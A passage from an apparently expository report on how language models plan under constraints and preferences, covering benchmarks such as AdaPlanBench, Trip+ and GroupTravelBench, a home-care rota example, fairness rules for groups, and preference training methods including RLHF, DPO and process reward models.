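To separate the abilities, Huang and colleagues used item response theory, which psychologists developed for scoring educational tests. In its simplest form, a model with ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly with probability σ(θ − b), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The probability is 50% when ability equals difficulty and rises as ability exceeds it. With two abilities that are both necessary, the formula becomes

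P(correct) = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)

Suppose a model exceeds the difficulty by 3 on the first ability and falls short by 2 on the second. The two factors are about 0.95 and 0.12, so it succeeds about 11% of the time. However much the first ability improves, its success rate can't exceed about 12%. If strength in one ability could make up for weakness in the other, the same model would succeed about 73% of the time, because σ(3 − 2) is about 0.73.

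The version with two necessary abilities gave the best balance between accuracy and simplicity. It correctly predicted 86.1% of the answers held back from the fitting, compared with 84.7% for a single ability. The gain is small, but the two abilities responded very differently to changes in the language model. For each unit increase in the logarithm of model size, the ability to judge single steps rose by 4.34, while the ability to judge what is reachable rose by 0.07. Letting the model reason before answering raised the first by 1.81 and lowered the second by 0.39. An increase of one unit in either ability multiplies the odds on that part of the formula by about 2.7.

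One failed run shows poor judgement of reachability. In a delivery problem with three airports, the model had to name an action that could never become possible. Unloading the plane at a place with no airport would have been correct, but the model named a flight between two of the airports, which was possible immediately. It had written that flights need an airport at each end, but it inferred which places were airports from the plane's starting position instead of using the list in the problem. It also wrote a reminder to check whether other places might be airports and never checked.

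Huang and colleagues also tested whether models fail because they can't list the possibilities. When they gave Qwen3.5-27B a complete list of the facts that could become true, its accuracy on questions about reachable facts rose from 56.9% to 70.0%. When it had to write a program to produce the list itself, it scored only 35.4%. A list of possible actions raised its accuracy at naming an impossible one only from 6.9% to 10.0%, and its accuracy at naming facts that every successful plan must pass through fell slightly. The inability to list possibilities therefore explains failures on reachable facts better than it explains the other two types of failure.

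The study tested only small models, with at most 27 billion parameters, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that larger ones may behave differently. Corrêa and colleagues' results for frontier models give reason to expect this, since Gemini 3.1 Pro performed about as well as classical planners. Still, finding one route to a goal is easier than showing that no route exists, and a model can often find a route by repeating a familiar pattern. Sokoban, one of Gemini's weaker domains in those tests, requires recognising positions from which a box can never reach its target. This result is consistent with the two-ability account but doesn't test it. Operators need to know whether a model can recognise an impossible request, and neither study settles this for frontier models.

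### Constraints that arrive late

People often add conditions after they have seen a plan. *Flex-TravelPlanner* (Oh, Kim and Oh, 2025) measured how this affects GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. It used 120 TravelPlanner requests and presented each one's constraints either all at once or over two or three messages. Only the timing differed between versions. Some constraints were local, such as the type of room, while the budget applied to the whole trip. The table shows the percentage of plans that stayed within budget.

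| When the model received the budget | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| With everything else, in one message | 52 | 44 |
| In the first of two messages, before a local constraint | 47 | 45 |
| In the second of two messages | 63 | 67 |
| In the second of three messages, before a local constraint | 54 | 52 |
| In the last of three messages | 62 | 56 |

(The paper's text gives Llama's 45% as 52%.) Both models kept to the budget most often when they received it last. Compliance with local constraints varied much less with the order. Almost every choice in the trip affects whether the plan stays within budget, so any later change can break that constraint. This fits the account of coupled choices, but the models may also give the newest message too much weight, and this experiment can't separate the two explanations.

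In a second test, Oh and colleagues added a wish that the budget couldn't cover, such as eating a certain cuisine several times "if possible". The right response is to give up the wish, because the budget is a hard constraint. In 134 such cases, GPT-4o exceeded the budget to satisfy the wish 59.0% of the time, and Llama did so 61.9% of the time. Both models date from 2024, so newer ones may behave differently.

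*AdaPlanBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) covers newer models and hides far more constraints from them. It uses 307 household tasks, such as removing wrinkles from a suit. At medium difficulty, a task has on average about 20 constraints from the world, such as having no iron, and 22 from the user, such as avoiding tools that produce high heat. The model learns of a constraint only when it proposes a plan that violates it, and then it has to try again. The model fails a task if it reaches the turn limit or goes two turns in a row without succeeding or uncovering a new constraint.

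GPT-5 did best, completing 67.75% of tasks successfully, while Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 34.53%. To succeed, a plan had to meet every constraint and also score at least 4 out of 5 for feasibility, physical plausibility, effectiveness and safety. Gemini's final plans met every constraint in 91.2% of tasks, slightly more than GPT-5's 89.6%, so most of Gemini's failures were due to low scores on the other criteria.

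Models sometimes violated constraints they had already learned about. The ten models averaged 0.3 such violations per task for world constraints and 0.5 for user constraints. User constraints were also harder when Liu and colleagues tested each kind separately, possibly because a single user constraint can exclude many options. For example, having no iron rules out only the iron, while avoiding high heat rules out a steamer as well.

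Two further experiments help to explain the repeated violations. When Liu and colleagues listed all the known constraints in every message, the share of plans that met them typically rose by 5 to 15 percentage points, so losing track of earlier constraints was part of the problem. In the other experiment, models revised their plans after receiving feedback on quality. The success rate rose by about 10 points, but the share of plans that met every constraint fell by about 20 points for the two proprietary models and 40 for the two open ones. The revisions broke constraints that the models had previously satisfied. This is more direct evidence than the DeepPlanning labels that models struggle with coupled choices, because the researchers changed one thing and observed the result.

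The benchmark has limits as a guide to practice. Language models judge both the constraints and the plans, although human annotators largely agreed with the models' quality scores. The constraints also come from tools that other models had used in sample plans, so they tend to block the obvious solutions more than constraints in a real household usually would.

### What better models can and cannot fix

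Newer and larger models make fewer errors from mishandling information they already have. In *AdaPlanBench*, GPT-5 repeated violations of world constraints about 0.2 times per task, compared with almost once for the smaller GPT-5 Nano. The ability to judge single steps rose steeply with size even among small models. Coupled choices have probably become easier too. On the leaderboard kept by Qwen (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 produced about half as many faulty travel plans as Opus 4.5. That drop would be hard to explain without a fall in the most common type of error, though there is no comparable analysis of the newer model's mistakes. It is still unclear whether scale also improves judgement of what is reachable above 27 billion parameters.

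Models also break constraints because they lack information. A better model is more likely to look up opening hours or seat numbers if it has a tool that supplies them, but no model can look up something that nobody recorded. In *AdaPlanBench*, a model can't know that the user dislikes high heat until it proposes the iron, so its first violation is weak evidence of its ability. If nurse A called in sick and nobody updated the rota, even a perfect planner would send her to P3. The home-care service can prevent that error by keeping the rota current, or by having the system check with someone who knows whether she is available before it assigns the visit.

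## Why can a valid plan still be the wrong plan for its user?

A valid plan can still be one that nobody wants to carry out. In the home-care example, either P1 or P2 has to accept nurse B. If P1 has dementia and strangers distress her, giving nurse A to P2 is a poor plan, even though it is valid and divides the work evenly. P2 may also have a good reason for wanting A. Better search or more careful arithmetic would not reveal any of this, and the dispatcher may not know about the dementia either, since P1's family may not think to mention it until they see B's name on the schedule.

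Preferences are a separate problem from constraints. People state only some of their preferences and form others while they look at options. These preferences often conflict, and when one plan serves several people, someone has to decide whose preferences count for more.

### Preferences that form during planning

Much planning software treats the first request as a full account of what the person wants. *How Constraints and Preferences Shape Travel Planning* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2026) examines how closely this matches the way people plan. In the summer of 2024, the researchers interviewed eight travellers, aged 21 to 38. Each traveller described a recent trip and how it was planned, then spent about half an hour with each of two AI tools, Google's Gemini chatbot and Tripadvisor's trip planner, thinking aloud while exploring a destination. The researchers also interviewed nine travel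 agents, with between two and more than forty years of experience, about plans they had made for clients.

The travellers often couldn't say at the start what they wanted. One found her taste in hotels too abstract to put into keywords, so she preferred to browse until she recognised a good one. While planning a trip to Japan, she saw a picture of red maple leaves and began looking for places where the autumn colour would still be out. She couldn't have mentioned that wish in a questionnaire on the first day because she didn't have it yet. Another traveller started with a vague requirement, that restaurants be suitable for her child, which became more precise when she read a review calling one place the noisiest the reviewer had ever visited and ruled it out.

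Whether a user wants something also depends on what else is in the plan. A traveller who said he was generally interested in museums received an itinerary with four museum visits in three days. Each visit matched his request, but he objected to having four.

### How travel agents find out what clients want

Sun and colleagues sorted what they heard into 11 actions. Four make preferences explicit: stating them, discovering them through examples, inferring them from past experience and refining vague ones. Five apply those preferences to a plan: laying out its structure, building it around the most important items, explaining why each item is there, checking that each preference is realistic and looking for conflicts. The other two, shortlisting options and postponing decisions, keep the plan flexible.

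The agents did much of their work before they proposed anything. Their intake forms often came back incomplete, so they relied on conversation. One asked new clients about a memorable experience from an earlier trip. When a couple of them described a special meal in Paris, she concluded food would matter on the next trip too. Another asked clients who liked hiking whether they meant paved paths or dirt mountain trails. Agents also challenged requests, such as a four-day holiday in the Maldives for someone who hadn't realised how long the flights would take.

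The AI tools tended to go straight to an itinerary. Gemini scheduled leisure activities for one traveller during the conference that was the reason for the trip. Another traveller asked to stay in the northern part of an unfamiliar destination and to see a certain waterfall, which was in the south. Gemini included the waterfall without pointing out the conflict. Tripadvisor counted beaches as "nature", but the traveller who had selected that interest did not. One participant valued the speed because Gemini had saved him from researching each place himself, but another noticed that a Google search turned up a famous zoo that Gemini had left out.

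These interviews show how plans go wrong but not how often, because the sample is small and came from the researchers' own contacts. The comparison also favours the agents, because Sun and colleagues invited them partly for their good online reviews and relied on their descriptions of their own work. The researchers watched the AI tools directly, in short sessions with people who had never planned a trip that way. Both tools date from 2024, so these faults may since have been fixed. The evidence about how people form preferences should stay relevant for longer, because it doesn't depend on the software.

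### Trip+ and the gap between requirements and experience

*Trip+* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, June 2026) tested 18 more recent models on conversations instead of single requests. The benchmark has 153 conversations, with 570 user messages in total, about trips among 40 Chinese cities. The model receives 11 search tools and a traveller's profile, which might describe an older person who needs a relaxed pace and little walking. Two to four further messages then change the task, for example because a child joins the party or rain threatens an outdoor visit.

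After every message, the model must choose among three kinds of response.

| Response | When it is right | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Give a full plan | The request is clear enough to act on | The user adds a child to the party |
| Ask a question | A missing detail or an unresolved conflict blocks the plan | The user says "change the restaurant" without naming a day or meal |
| Report that no plan exists | The constraints are clear, the user has allowed this answer and the search results prove it | Every route on a fixed date costs more than the budget |

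If the model chooses the wrong kind of response, the benchmark doesn't score the plan. Otherwise, a program checks whether the itinerary is feasible, how many hard constraints it meets and how well it fits the traveller's profile. For a traveller who wants a relaxed pace, an itinerary earns full marks for fit if its busiest day has three attractions, half marks if it has four and none if it has five.

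The last score comes from simulated travellers. Four language models each go through the itinerary one activity at a time, playing the person in the profile, and rate physical comfort, surroundings, schedule, budget and enjoyment from 1 to 5. The benchmark averages each model's applicable ratings, rescales the average to 0–1 using S = (average − 1)/4, and takes the median of the four models' scores.

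| Model | Right kind of response | Hard constraints met | Fit with profile | Simulated traveller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.854 | 0.905 | 0.639 | 0.508 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.754 | 0.811 | 0.585 | 0.518 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.791 | 0.838 | 0.626 | 0.510 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.904 | 0.763 | 0.573 | 0.492 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.691 | 0.459 | 0.584 | 0.514 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that a feasible itinerary doesn't necessarily suit the traveller. Simulated travellers gave their highest score, 0.5184, to GPT-5.4. That corresponds to about 3.07 out of 5, which the judges' instructions describe as acceptable with visible trade-offs. A closer study of Gemini 3.1 Pro also supports the conclusion. The model scored at least 0.95 on dates, hotels, party size and budget, but only 0.39 on comfort and pace, even though it had the traveller's profile throughout. Pacing problems, such as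 too many activities or too little rest, appeared in 99% of the plans they examined.

In the benchmark, a "valid plan" has passed only the first check, on the kind of response. Gemini's 0.905 is a constraint-level score, and 24% of those plans broke a stated transport requirement. Some of the discomfort therefore occurred in plans that were not strictly valid, which weakens the conclusion.

The simulated travellers also gave all 18 models similar scores, from 0.4755 to 0.5184, or 2.90 to 3.07 out of 5. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B met the smallest share of hard constraints and still scored higher than Gemini, which met the largest. This is partly by design, since the judges were instructed not to assess the stated requirements again. But the scores differ by less than a fifth of a point, so they are poor evidence that one model pleases travellers more than another.

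Trip+ gives clearer evidence about memory. It measures separately whether a new plan meets the latest request and whether it still meets earlier ones. GPT-5.4 scored 0.56 for the latest request and 0.55 for earlier ones, while Gemini scored 0.74 and 0.77. In conversations where the traveller's needs kept changing, Gemini's score for meeting earlier requests had fallen to 0.71 by the fourth message. When bad weather or a closure disrupted the trip, Gemini chose the right kind of response 90% of the time but scored only 0.60 for meeting the new conditions.

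The benchmark tests only a narrow kind of asking, because its instructions tell the model to plan by default and to ask only when something blocks the plan. A model would lose marks if it responded to a complete first request with the travel agent's question about a memorable trip. *Beyond Itinerary Planning* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests three abilities separately: solving a travel problem alone, drawing out unstated preferences and recognising a request that the model can't fulfil. Even advanced models were uneven across the three, so an operator shouldn't infer one ability from another.

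### What a simulated user can show

Simulated users allow some measurements that would be difficult with real people. Because the researchers wrote the hidden preferences, they can count how many a model discovered. They can also give every model the same task. The results are informative only to the extent that the simulated users behave like real ones.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 user simulators, all dealing with the same AI agent, on 165 customer-service tasks such as changing a flight. The simulators cooperated more readily, gave more information at the start and seldom objected when the agent made a mistake. As a result, the agent succeeded more often with them than with people. The simulators also gave higher ratings, with GPT-5.1's overall scores exceeding people's by 18% of the rating scale.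 On an index of similarity to human users, the best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100, while separate groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7.

The choice of simulator also affects how well an agent appears to perform. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran retail tasks with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Changing the model that played the customer altered the agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. Tests with simulated customers underestimated the agent's performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones.

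Neither study involved planning, so the size of these errors may not carry over to Trip+. If its judges are as generous as the simulators in customer service, real travellers would be less satisfied than the scores suggest. But the judges can also be too strict. One marked down an activity for an "early start" at 09:02. Human reviewers checked 50 itineraries and found 93% of the ratings consistent with the itinerary, the profile and the scoring guide. This shows that the judges mostly followed the guide, but not that a real person would have come home tired. Chen and colleagues say that simulated ratings should never replace feedback from people.

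These travel benchmarks also set their simulated users' preferences before the conversation begins. A script can include a change of mind in the third message, but the change doesn't depend on anything the model showed the user. A model therefore gets no credit for giving a traveller a new idea, for example by showing her a picture of maple leaves.

### One plan for several people

Most trips and nearly all rotas serve more than one person. *GroupTravelBench* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) contains 650 trips for groups of two to six simulated travellers. Each member, apart from very young children, has a private list of things they must have, would prefer, would rather avoid or will not accept. Members state one to three of these at the start and reveal the rest mainly when the model asks. In 77% of the groups, at least one member wants something that another dislikes. The model talks with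 everyone in a group chat and can ask a member to compromise. It can also split the group for part of a day, but it loses points for doing so.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro discovered 64% of the members' preferences, and none of the other eight models found more than 31%. GPT-5.1 averaged more rounds of conversation than DeepSeek (8.9 versus 7.3) but found less than half as many preferences. Models also rarely negotiated. Across four representative models, about two-thirds of the tasks ended without any agreed compromise. The models probably missed some conflicts because they had never learned of the preferences behind them.

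GroupTravelBench provides less evidence about plans that are valid but unsuitable, because few of its plans were valid. The best model on that measure, Qwen3.5-Plus, passed all nine feasibility checks only 12% of the time. By far the most common fault was leaving out the journey between two places in the same city, an omission a traveller could often fix.

Even a model given every preference would need a rule for combining them. Suppose the home-care service has three nurses, A, B and C, and three valid rotas for next month. In the first, C works every weekend. In the second, the nurses take turns, and in the third, all of them work split shifts. Each nurse scores each rota out of 10.

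| Rota | A | B | C | Total | Lowest score | Lowest ÷ highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C works every weekend | 9 | 9 | 2 | 20 | 2 | 22% |
| Weekends in turn | 6 | 6 | 5 | 17 | 5 | 83% |
| Split shifts for all | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 4 | 100% |

A planner that maximises total satisfaction chooses the first rota, while one that maximises the satisfaction of the worst-off nurse chooses the second. Neither choice is a mistake. The last column shows GroupTravelBench's measure of fairness, the lowest member's score divided by the highest. A planner that used only this measure would choose the third rota, even though all three nurses prefer the second, because the measure rewards equal scores even when they are low.

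One of the benchmark's main findings is that fairness fell from about 75% in groups of two to about 35% in groups of six, while average satisfaction rose. Cheng and colleagues take this as a sign that models satisfy a vocal majority at the expense of others. That may be so, but fairness could also fall because the gap between the highest and lowest scores tends to widen as a group gets larger, even if the planner treats everyone as well as before. Average satisfaction may have risen partly because the larger groups had longer trips to more cities, which gave the models more chances to score points.

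The first two rules assume that one person's 5 means the same as another's, and both reward people who score strategically. B could give the three rotas 2, 1 and 0 without changing her order of preference, and the worst-off rule would then choose the first rota, her favourite. If instead C gave the first rota 0 and the second 10, the totals would become 18 and 22, and the highest-total rule would choose the second, C's favourite. The service has to decide which rule it considers fair and how much to trust the scores. A language model can explain the consequences of each rule, but it can't find the right one by searching.

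### Not asking, forgetting and weighing wrongly

Suppose the service sends B to P1, and P1 is distressed. The same plan could have any of three causes, each needing a different remedy. The system may never have checked whether P1 had a special reason for wanting A. It may have recorded the dementia on Monday and lost the information when it revised the plan on Wednesday. Or it may have kept the information but given more weight to splitting the work evenly.

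If the system never asked, it needs to ask better questions and give people something to react to. Travel agents ask about past experience and show examples, and a planning system could show P1's family a draft schedule before making it final. But people tire of questions, as the agents' clients tired of forms, so the system should first ask about matters that would change the plan. P1's reason for wanting A decides between the two allocations, while her favourite time of day might make no difference.

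If the system forgot, another question would only annoy the family. The system needs a record of wishes separate from the conversation, and it should check every revised plan against that record. Repeating the known constraints in each message helped models in *AdaPlanBench*, which suggests this approach works at least in part. Sun and colleagues propose keeping each wish visible on screen with a priority the user can change, although they didn't build or test such a tool. Users also need a way to delete entries, or the system will keep planning around wishes they have given up.

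If the system had the information but weighed it wrongly, a longer record won't help, and someone has to correct the priorities. U-Define lets users mark a condition as hard or soft, which is the most important distinction. For finer choices, it may be easier to show the user two valid plans that differ on the disputed point and let them choose. Training a model on people's choices can improve its default weights, but P1's needs may be far from the average. When the people affected disagree, the service should choose its rule for combining their wishes before anyone sees the plans, so that nobody can pick a rule to get the plan they prefer.

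An operator can often distinguish the last two errors by repeating the relevant wish immediately before the system plans again. If the new plan satisfies the wish, the system had probably lost track of it. If the plan doesn't change, incorrect weighting is the more likely cause, unless a hard constraint rules the wish out.

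## What does preference training add to a planner?

A dispatcher who keeps moving P1 back to nurse A is showing a preference she may never state. Preference training, also called preference alignment, uses choices like hers to adjust a model so that people rank its outputs higher. Developers already do this to most language models before release. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a typical stage of training, meant to make answers helpful, honest and harmless.

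Planning researchers have applied preference training to plans, and success rates have usually risen. In most of their experiments, though, the "preferred" plan was one that worked or that another model scored highly, rather than one that people said they liked. There is therefore much better evidence that this training makes plans work than that it makes them suit users.

### From choices to scores

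The training data are pairs of plans. A dispatcher might see the request together with the two valid allocations of nurses, and pick one. Since people don't all choose alike, the usual method assumes that each plan y has a hidden score r(q, y) for the request q, and that the gap between two scores determines how often people choose one plan over the other:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | q) = σ(r(q, y₁) − r(q, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), as in item response theory

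Under the Bradley–Terry model, two plans with equal scores are each preferred half the time, and a plan that scores 0.85 higher than the other is preferred about 70% of the time.

A reward model is trained to estimate these scores. If y⁺ is the plan the person chose and y⁻ the one they rejected, training reduces the loss −log σ(r(q, y⁺) − r(q, y⁻)). If the reward model scores the chosen plan 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4, σ(0.8) is 0.69 and the loss is 0.37. If the scores were reversed, the loss would be 1.17 and training would correct them more strongly. Developers then train the planner itself to write plans that score well, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

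The scores reflect what most judges chose. If 70% of dispatchers prefer to split the work evenly, the even split scores 0.85 higher than the alternative, and the planner will tend to propose it for everyone, including P1. The model can learn to make an exception for patients with dementia if requests mention the condition and the training pairs include such cases. If requests don't mention it, more comparisons won't teach the model when to make the exception.

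### DPO

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) gets rid of the separate reward model. It relies on a mathematical result about the procedure above: the best possible planner would give each plan a probability proportional to π₀(y | q) · exp(r(q, y)/β). Here π₀(y | q) is the probability that the original model writes plan y for request q, and β is a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from that model. Rearranging gives

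r(q, y) = β log[π(y | q)/π₀(y | q)] + β log Z(q)

where π is the trained model and Z(q) is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Z(q) would be impossible to compute, because it is a sum over every plan the model could write. But it is the same for both plans in a pair, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Putting what remains into the reward model's loss gives the DPO loss, which training averages over all pairs:

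L = −log σ( β log[π(y⁺ | q)/π₀(y⁺ | q)] − β log[π(y⁻ | q)/π₀(y⁻ | q)] )

Suppose the dispatcher prefers to give A to P1, but the original model writes that plan with probability 0.20 and the even split with probability 0.40. With β = 0.1, the loss changes as follows.

| | Chosen plan | Rejected plan | σ(…) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.500 | 0.693 |
| After training, outcome 1 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.552 | 0.595 |
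| After training, outcome 2 | 0.10 | 0.025 | 0.552 | 0.595 |

In outcome 1, the chosen plan has become twice as likely and the rejected one a quarter as likely, so the bracket is 0.1 × (log 2 − log ¼), or 0.208. Outcome 2 has the same loss, even though the chosen plan is half as likely as before, because the loss depends only on how the two plans' probabilities have changed relative to each other. In outcome 2, the model writes something else 87.5% of the time, and nobody has judged those outputs. Among DPO's known problems, Xiao and colleagues list a related tendency to favour responses unlike any in the training data.

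They also report that reinforcement learning from human feedback keeps four models in memory and is hard to tune, while DPO needs two and is more stable. But they say DPO is more sensitive to mistaken labels and performs worse on unfamiliar requests.

Neither loss includes a term for constraints. If a hurried dispatcher picks the 240-minute day because both patients get the nurse they want, training on that choice makes the model more likely to produce the illegal plan. Some newer methods, such as *CARL* (2026), therefore add a reward for taking constraints into account.

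### One verdict on a long plan

A choice between two rotas doesn't reveal which visit decided it. If one of 20 visits is wrong, finding it can take five yes-or-no comparisons even when they are perfectly designed, because four answers can distinguish only 16 possibilities. Real comparisons are less informative, since two rotas usually differ in many places.

When DPO lowers the probability of a rejected rota, it tends to lower that of its 19 good visits as well, because the probability of a plan is the product of the probabilities of its steps. Xiao and colleagues give this as a reason why standard DPO is less effective on tasks with long chains of reasoning. If two plans are identical up to a certain step, however, the terms for the shared steps cancel in the loss, so the preference applies only to the steps that follow. Pairs that branch at a single decision are therefore much more informative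 than pairs of unrelated plans.

A process reward model deals with the problem by scoring each step. It might give 19 visits 0.9 and the faulty one 0.1, so that a planner knows which visit to change. This works best when a fault belongs to one step, which is often not the case in planning. Suppose A's day lists P1, P2 and P3 in that order. The first two visits take 150 minutes, and the total passes 210 only at P3. A model that scores the visits in order would probably mark down P3, the one patient whom A has to treat. It would have to score each visit in the context of the whole day to identify P1 or P2 as the one to move.

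### A search guided by step scores

In *Constrained Human Preference Alignment for Natural Language Planning with LLMs*, Zhou, Hong and colleagues (2025) use DPO to train a process reward model that scores plans. The model then guides a search that improves the plans.

1. A language model writes a population of N candidate plans.
2. The process reward model gives each step t of a plan x a score rₜ(x). The sum, R(x) = r₁(x) + r₂(x) + … + r_D(x), is the plan's fitness, where D is the number of steps. In a trip, each step is a day.
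3. A four-stage procedure rewrites the weak parts. It identifies segments that score poorly or break a constraint, produces written feedback on them, rewrites them, and generates a revised plan.
4. The revised plans join the population, and the cycle repeats until the search has used up its allowance of evaluations.

The rewriting can work within one plan or merge good segments from two. Merging has obvious risks. Taking A's day from the first valid allocation (P1 and P3) and B's day from the second (P1 and P4) would send both nurses to P1 and nobody to P2. The search therefore has to check constraints as well as preferences, and Zhou and colleagues propose a metric that combines them:

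f(x) = R(x) − γ₁g_env(x) − γ₂g_com(x) − γ₃g_hard(x)

The three g terms measure violations of environmental feasibility, common sense and hard constraints, and the γ terms are their weights. An invalid plan can outscore a valid one if its preference score is high enough to outweigh the penalties.

They tested the method on TravelPlanner and on two tasks from Natural Plan, a benchmark of planning requests in ordinary language. They also used three reward models, built on Llama, Gemma and Qwen, to score the results for human preference.

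| Method | TravelPlanner (%) | Trips (%) | Meetings (%) | Llama score | Gemma score | Qwen score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 3.56 | 18.19 | 18.82 | 86.17 | 82.36 | 82.58 |
| Best of N attempts | 55.28 | 74.77 | 67.76 | 86.87 | 81.57 | 84.22 |
| Repeated revision | 80.52 | 72.01 | 61.91 | 87.30 | 82.93 | 80.85 |
| Tree of Thoughts | 49.76 | 41.80 | 52.67 | 85.43 | 83.93 | 84.59 |
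| Full method | 84.31 | 87.11 | 80.74 | 89.03 | 86.44 | 86.15 |

The full method had the highest success rate on all three tasks. On TravelPlanner, it beat the best alternative, repeated revision, by about 4 points. On the other two tasks, it beat the best alternative, choosing the best of N attempts, by 12 to 13 points.

The preference scores are much less convincing. A single attempt almost never produced a successful TravelPlanner plan, yet the Llama-based reward model scored it 86.17, less than three points below the full method. Small differences could still matter if the scores vary little, but each of the three reward models also ranked at least one far more successful method below the single attempt. The Qwen-based model gave its lowest score to repeated revision, the second most successful method on TravelPlanner. The scores evidently reflect something other than whether a plan works.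 That might be taste, but this can't be checked because no people rated the plans.

The success rates are also hard to interpret. The two-page paper doesn't report the language model that wrote the plans, the number of test requests or the penalty weights. It doesn't make clear whether "successful rate" means the usual full-plan pass rate or a figure based on the new metric.

More importantly, Zhou and colleagues report no version of their search without the preference model. The step scores may have improved the search, but by how much can't be determined from the published results. Search can work well without preference training. *Evolving Deeper LLM Thinking* (2025) describes an earlier method that also generates, recombines and refines candidate plans, using any available program that can evaluate a solution. It significantly outperformed best-of-N and sequential revision on the same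 two benchmarks with a comparable amount of compute. Zhou and colleagues cite this method but leave it out of their comparison.

### People's choices and what helps them

Asking people which plan they prefer can also mislead. In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) gave 126 people 300 multi-step maths and trivia questions, with two sets of step-by-step instructions, or plans, for answering each. Participants first said which plan they thought would help more, and then followed one assigned at random. This produced 5,584 comparisons and 4,388 attempts to carry out a plan.

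The plan most people preferred was also the more helpful one, measured by speed and accuracy, for 52.0% of the maths questions and 55.7% of the trivia questions, compared with 50% for guessing. Individual tastes didn't explain the result, because people did about as well with the plan they had rejected as with the one they had chosen.

One question was how many three-point shots a basketball player made per game. Most people preferred a plan to work out the season's total first, probably because the approach was familiar. Only 30% of those who followed it were right on the first try, compared with 100% of those who followed the other plan. Other plans failed for reasons nobody could see in advance, such as a suggested search that led to an irrelevant page.

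Six leading reward models did little better, picking the helpful plan 51% to 60% of the time. They agreed with people's preferences in only 53% to 67% of cases, which is another reason to doubt that the reward models in the previous experiment measured what people would like. That experiment used different models and a different kind of plan, however, so the figures don't carry over directly.

The results apply only partly to trips and rotas. A maths plan is meant to get the right answer, whereas a holiday is largely meant to be enjoyed, so a traveller's preference is itself evidence that the plan is good. But a traveller looking at an itinerary can't easily see that a transfer is too short, and a nurse may approve a rota that turns out to be exhausting. Balepur and colleagues recommend training on what happens when people use a plan. For the home-care service, that would mean recording how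 the visits went as well as which rota the dispatcher picked.

### When "preferred" means "it worked"

Two methods from 2025 use DPO to learn from what happens when software agents carry out plans in simulated environments, but neither collects preferences from people.

*MPO* (Xiong, Song and colleagues, 2025) trains a small model to write "meta plans", short outlines that guide a separate agent. For the task of looking at a CD under a desk lamp, the outline is to go where the CD may be, pick it up, go to the lamp and use it. The small model first learns from outlines that GPT-4o extracted from successful runs and people then corrected. It then writes five outlines for each training task, and an agent tries each one five times. Each outline is scored by the agent's average completion rate over those attempts. The best and worst outlines for a task become a training pair for DPO, unless all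 five score the same. Xiong and colleagues avoided human ratings partly because of the cost and partly because people's preferences may not match what helps an agent.

Wang, Fei and colleagues (2025), in *World Modeling Makes a Better Planner*, build pairs that branch at a single decision. Their models see images of a simulated home and choose one action at a time. At each point, a search tries several actions and scores them, giving equal weight to GPT-4o's opinion of their usefulness and to whether the simulator can execute them. When a path reaches the goal, each action on it becomes the preferred choice, and the alternatives at that point become the rejected ones. The "dual" part of the method adds a second DPO loss, which trains the model to predict what each action will do:

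L_total = L_action + λL_state

where λ sets the weight of the second loss and equals 1 in the experiments.

Both studies also tested models trained only on successful examples, so their results show what training on comparisons adds. The figures are success rates in per cent, except those for ScienceWorld, which include partial credit.

| Model and test | Starting point | Trained on examples | Then trained on pairs |
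|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with outlines, ALFWorld household tasks | 83.6 | 91.0 | 93.3 |
| GPT-4o with outlines, ScienceWorld experiments | 56.0 | 59.5 | 67.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with outlines, ALFWorld | 28.4 | 43.3 | 52.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B with outlines, ALFWorld | 75.4 | 73.9 | 82.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, simulated home | 5.8 | 44.6 | 53.9 |

In the first four rows, the training applies to the model that writes the outlines. The preference pairs helped in every case, but by different amounts. GPT-4o's improvement from 91.0 to 93.3 is three more tasks out of 134. Qwen2.5-7B did slightly worse with outlines from a model trained only on examples, but adding the pairs more than offset that loss.

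In the simulated home, the second loss raised Qwen2-VL-7B's success rate further, from 53.9% to 58.1%. In rooms absent from the training data, the rate rose from 57.6% to 61.5%. Compared with training on examples alone, the full method reduced dependency errors, such as trying to put down an object before picking it up, from 212 to 141, and wasted steps from 141 to 78. These reductions may help explain the higher success rates, since a model that can predict the result of an action is better placed to avoid both problems. Performance levelled off or fell slightly with the largest training sets.

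This is good evidence that comparisons can teach a model to plan more successfully, at least in simulations and with models that are now old. It doesn't show that they can teach a model which of two workable plans people prefer. A nurse-scheduling model trained this way would learn from pairs in which one rota worked and the other failed. Both valid allocations in the home-care example work, so neither would be marked as better and the pair would be left out of training.

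### Learning from travellers

Travel companies have records of what customers ask for and accept. *TripScore* (Qu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), a Trip.com study since updated with 2026 models, comes closest to training a planner on them. Of more than 300,000 requests in one month, 39.3% gave only destinations and a trip length, 38.3% were in the user's own words, and only 22.4% used the detailed checklist that most benchmarks assume.

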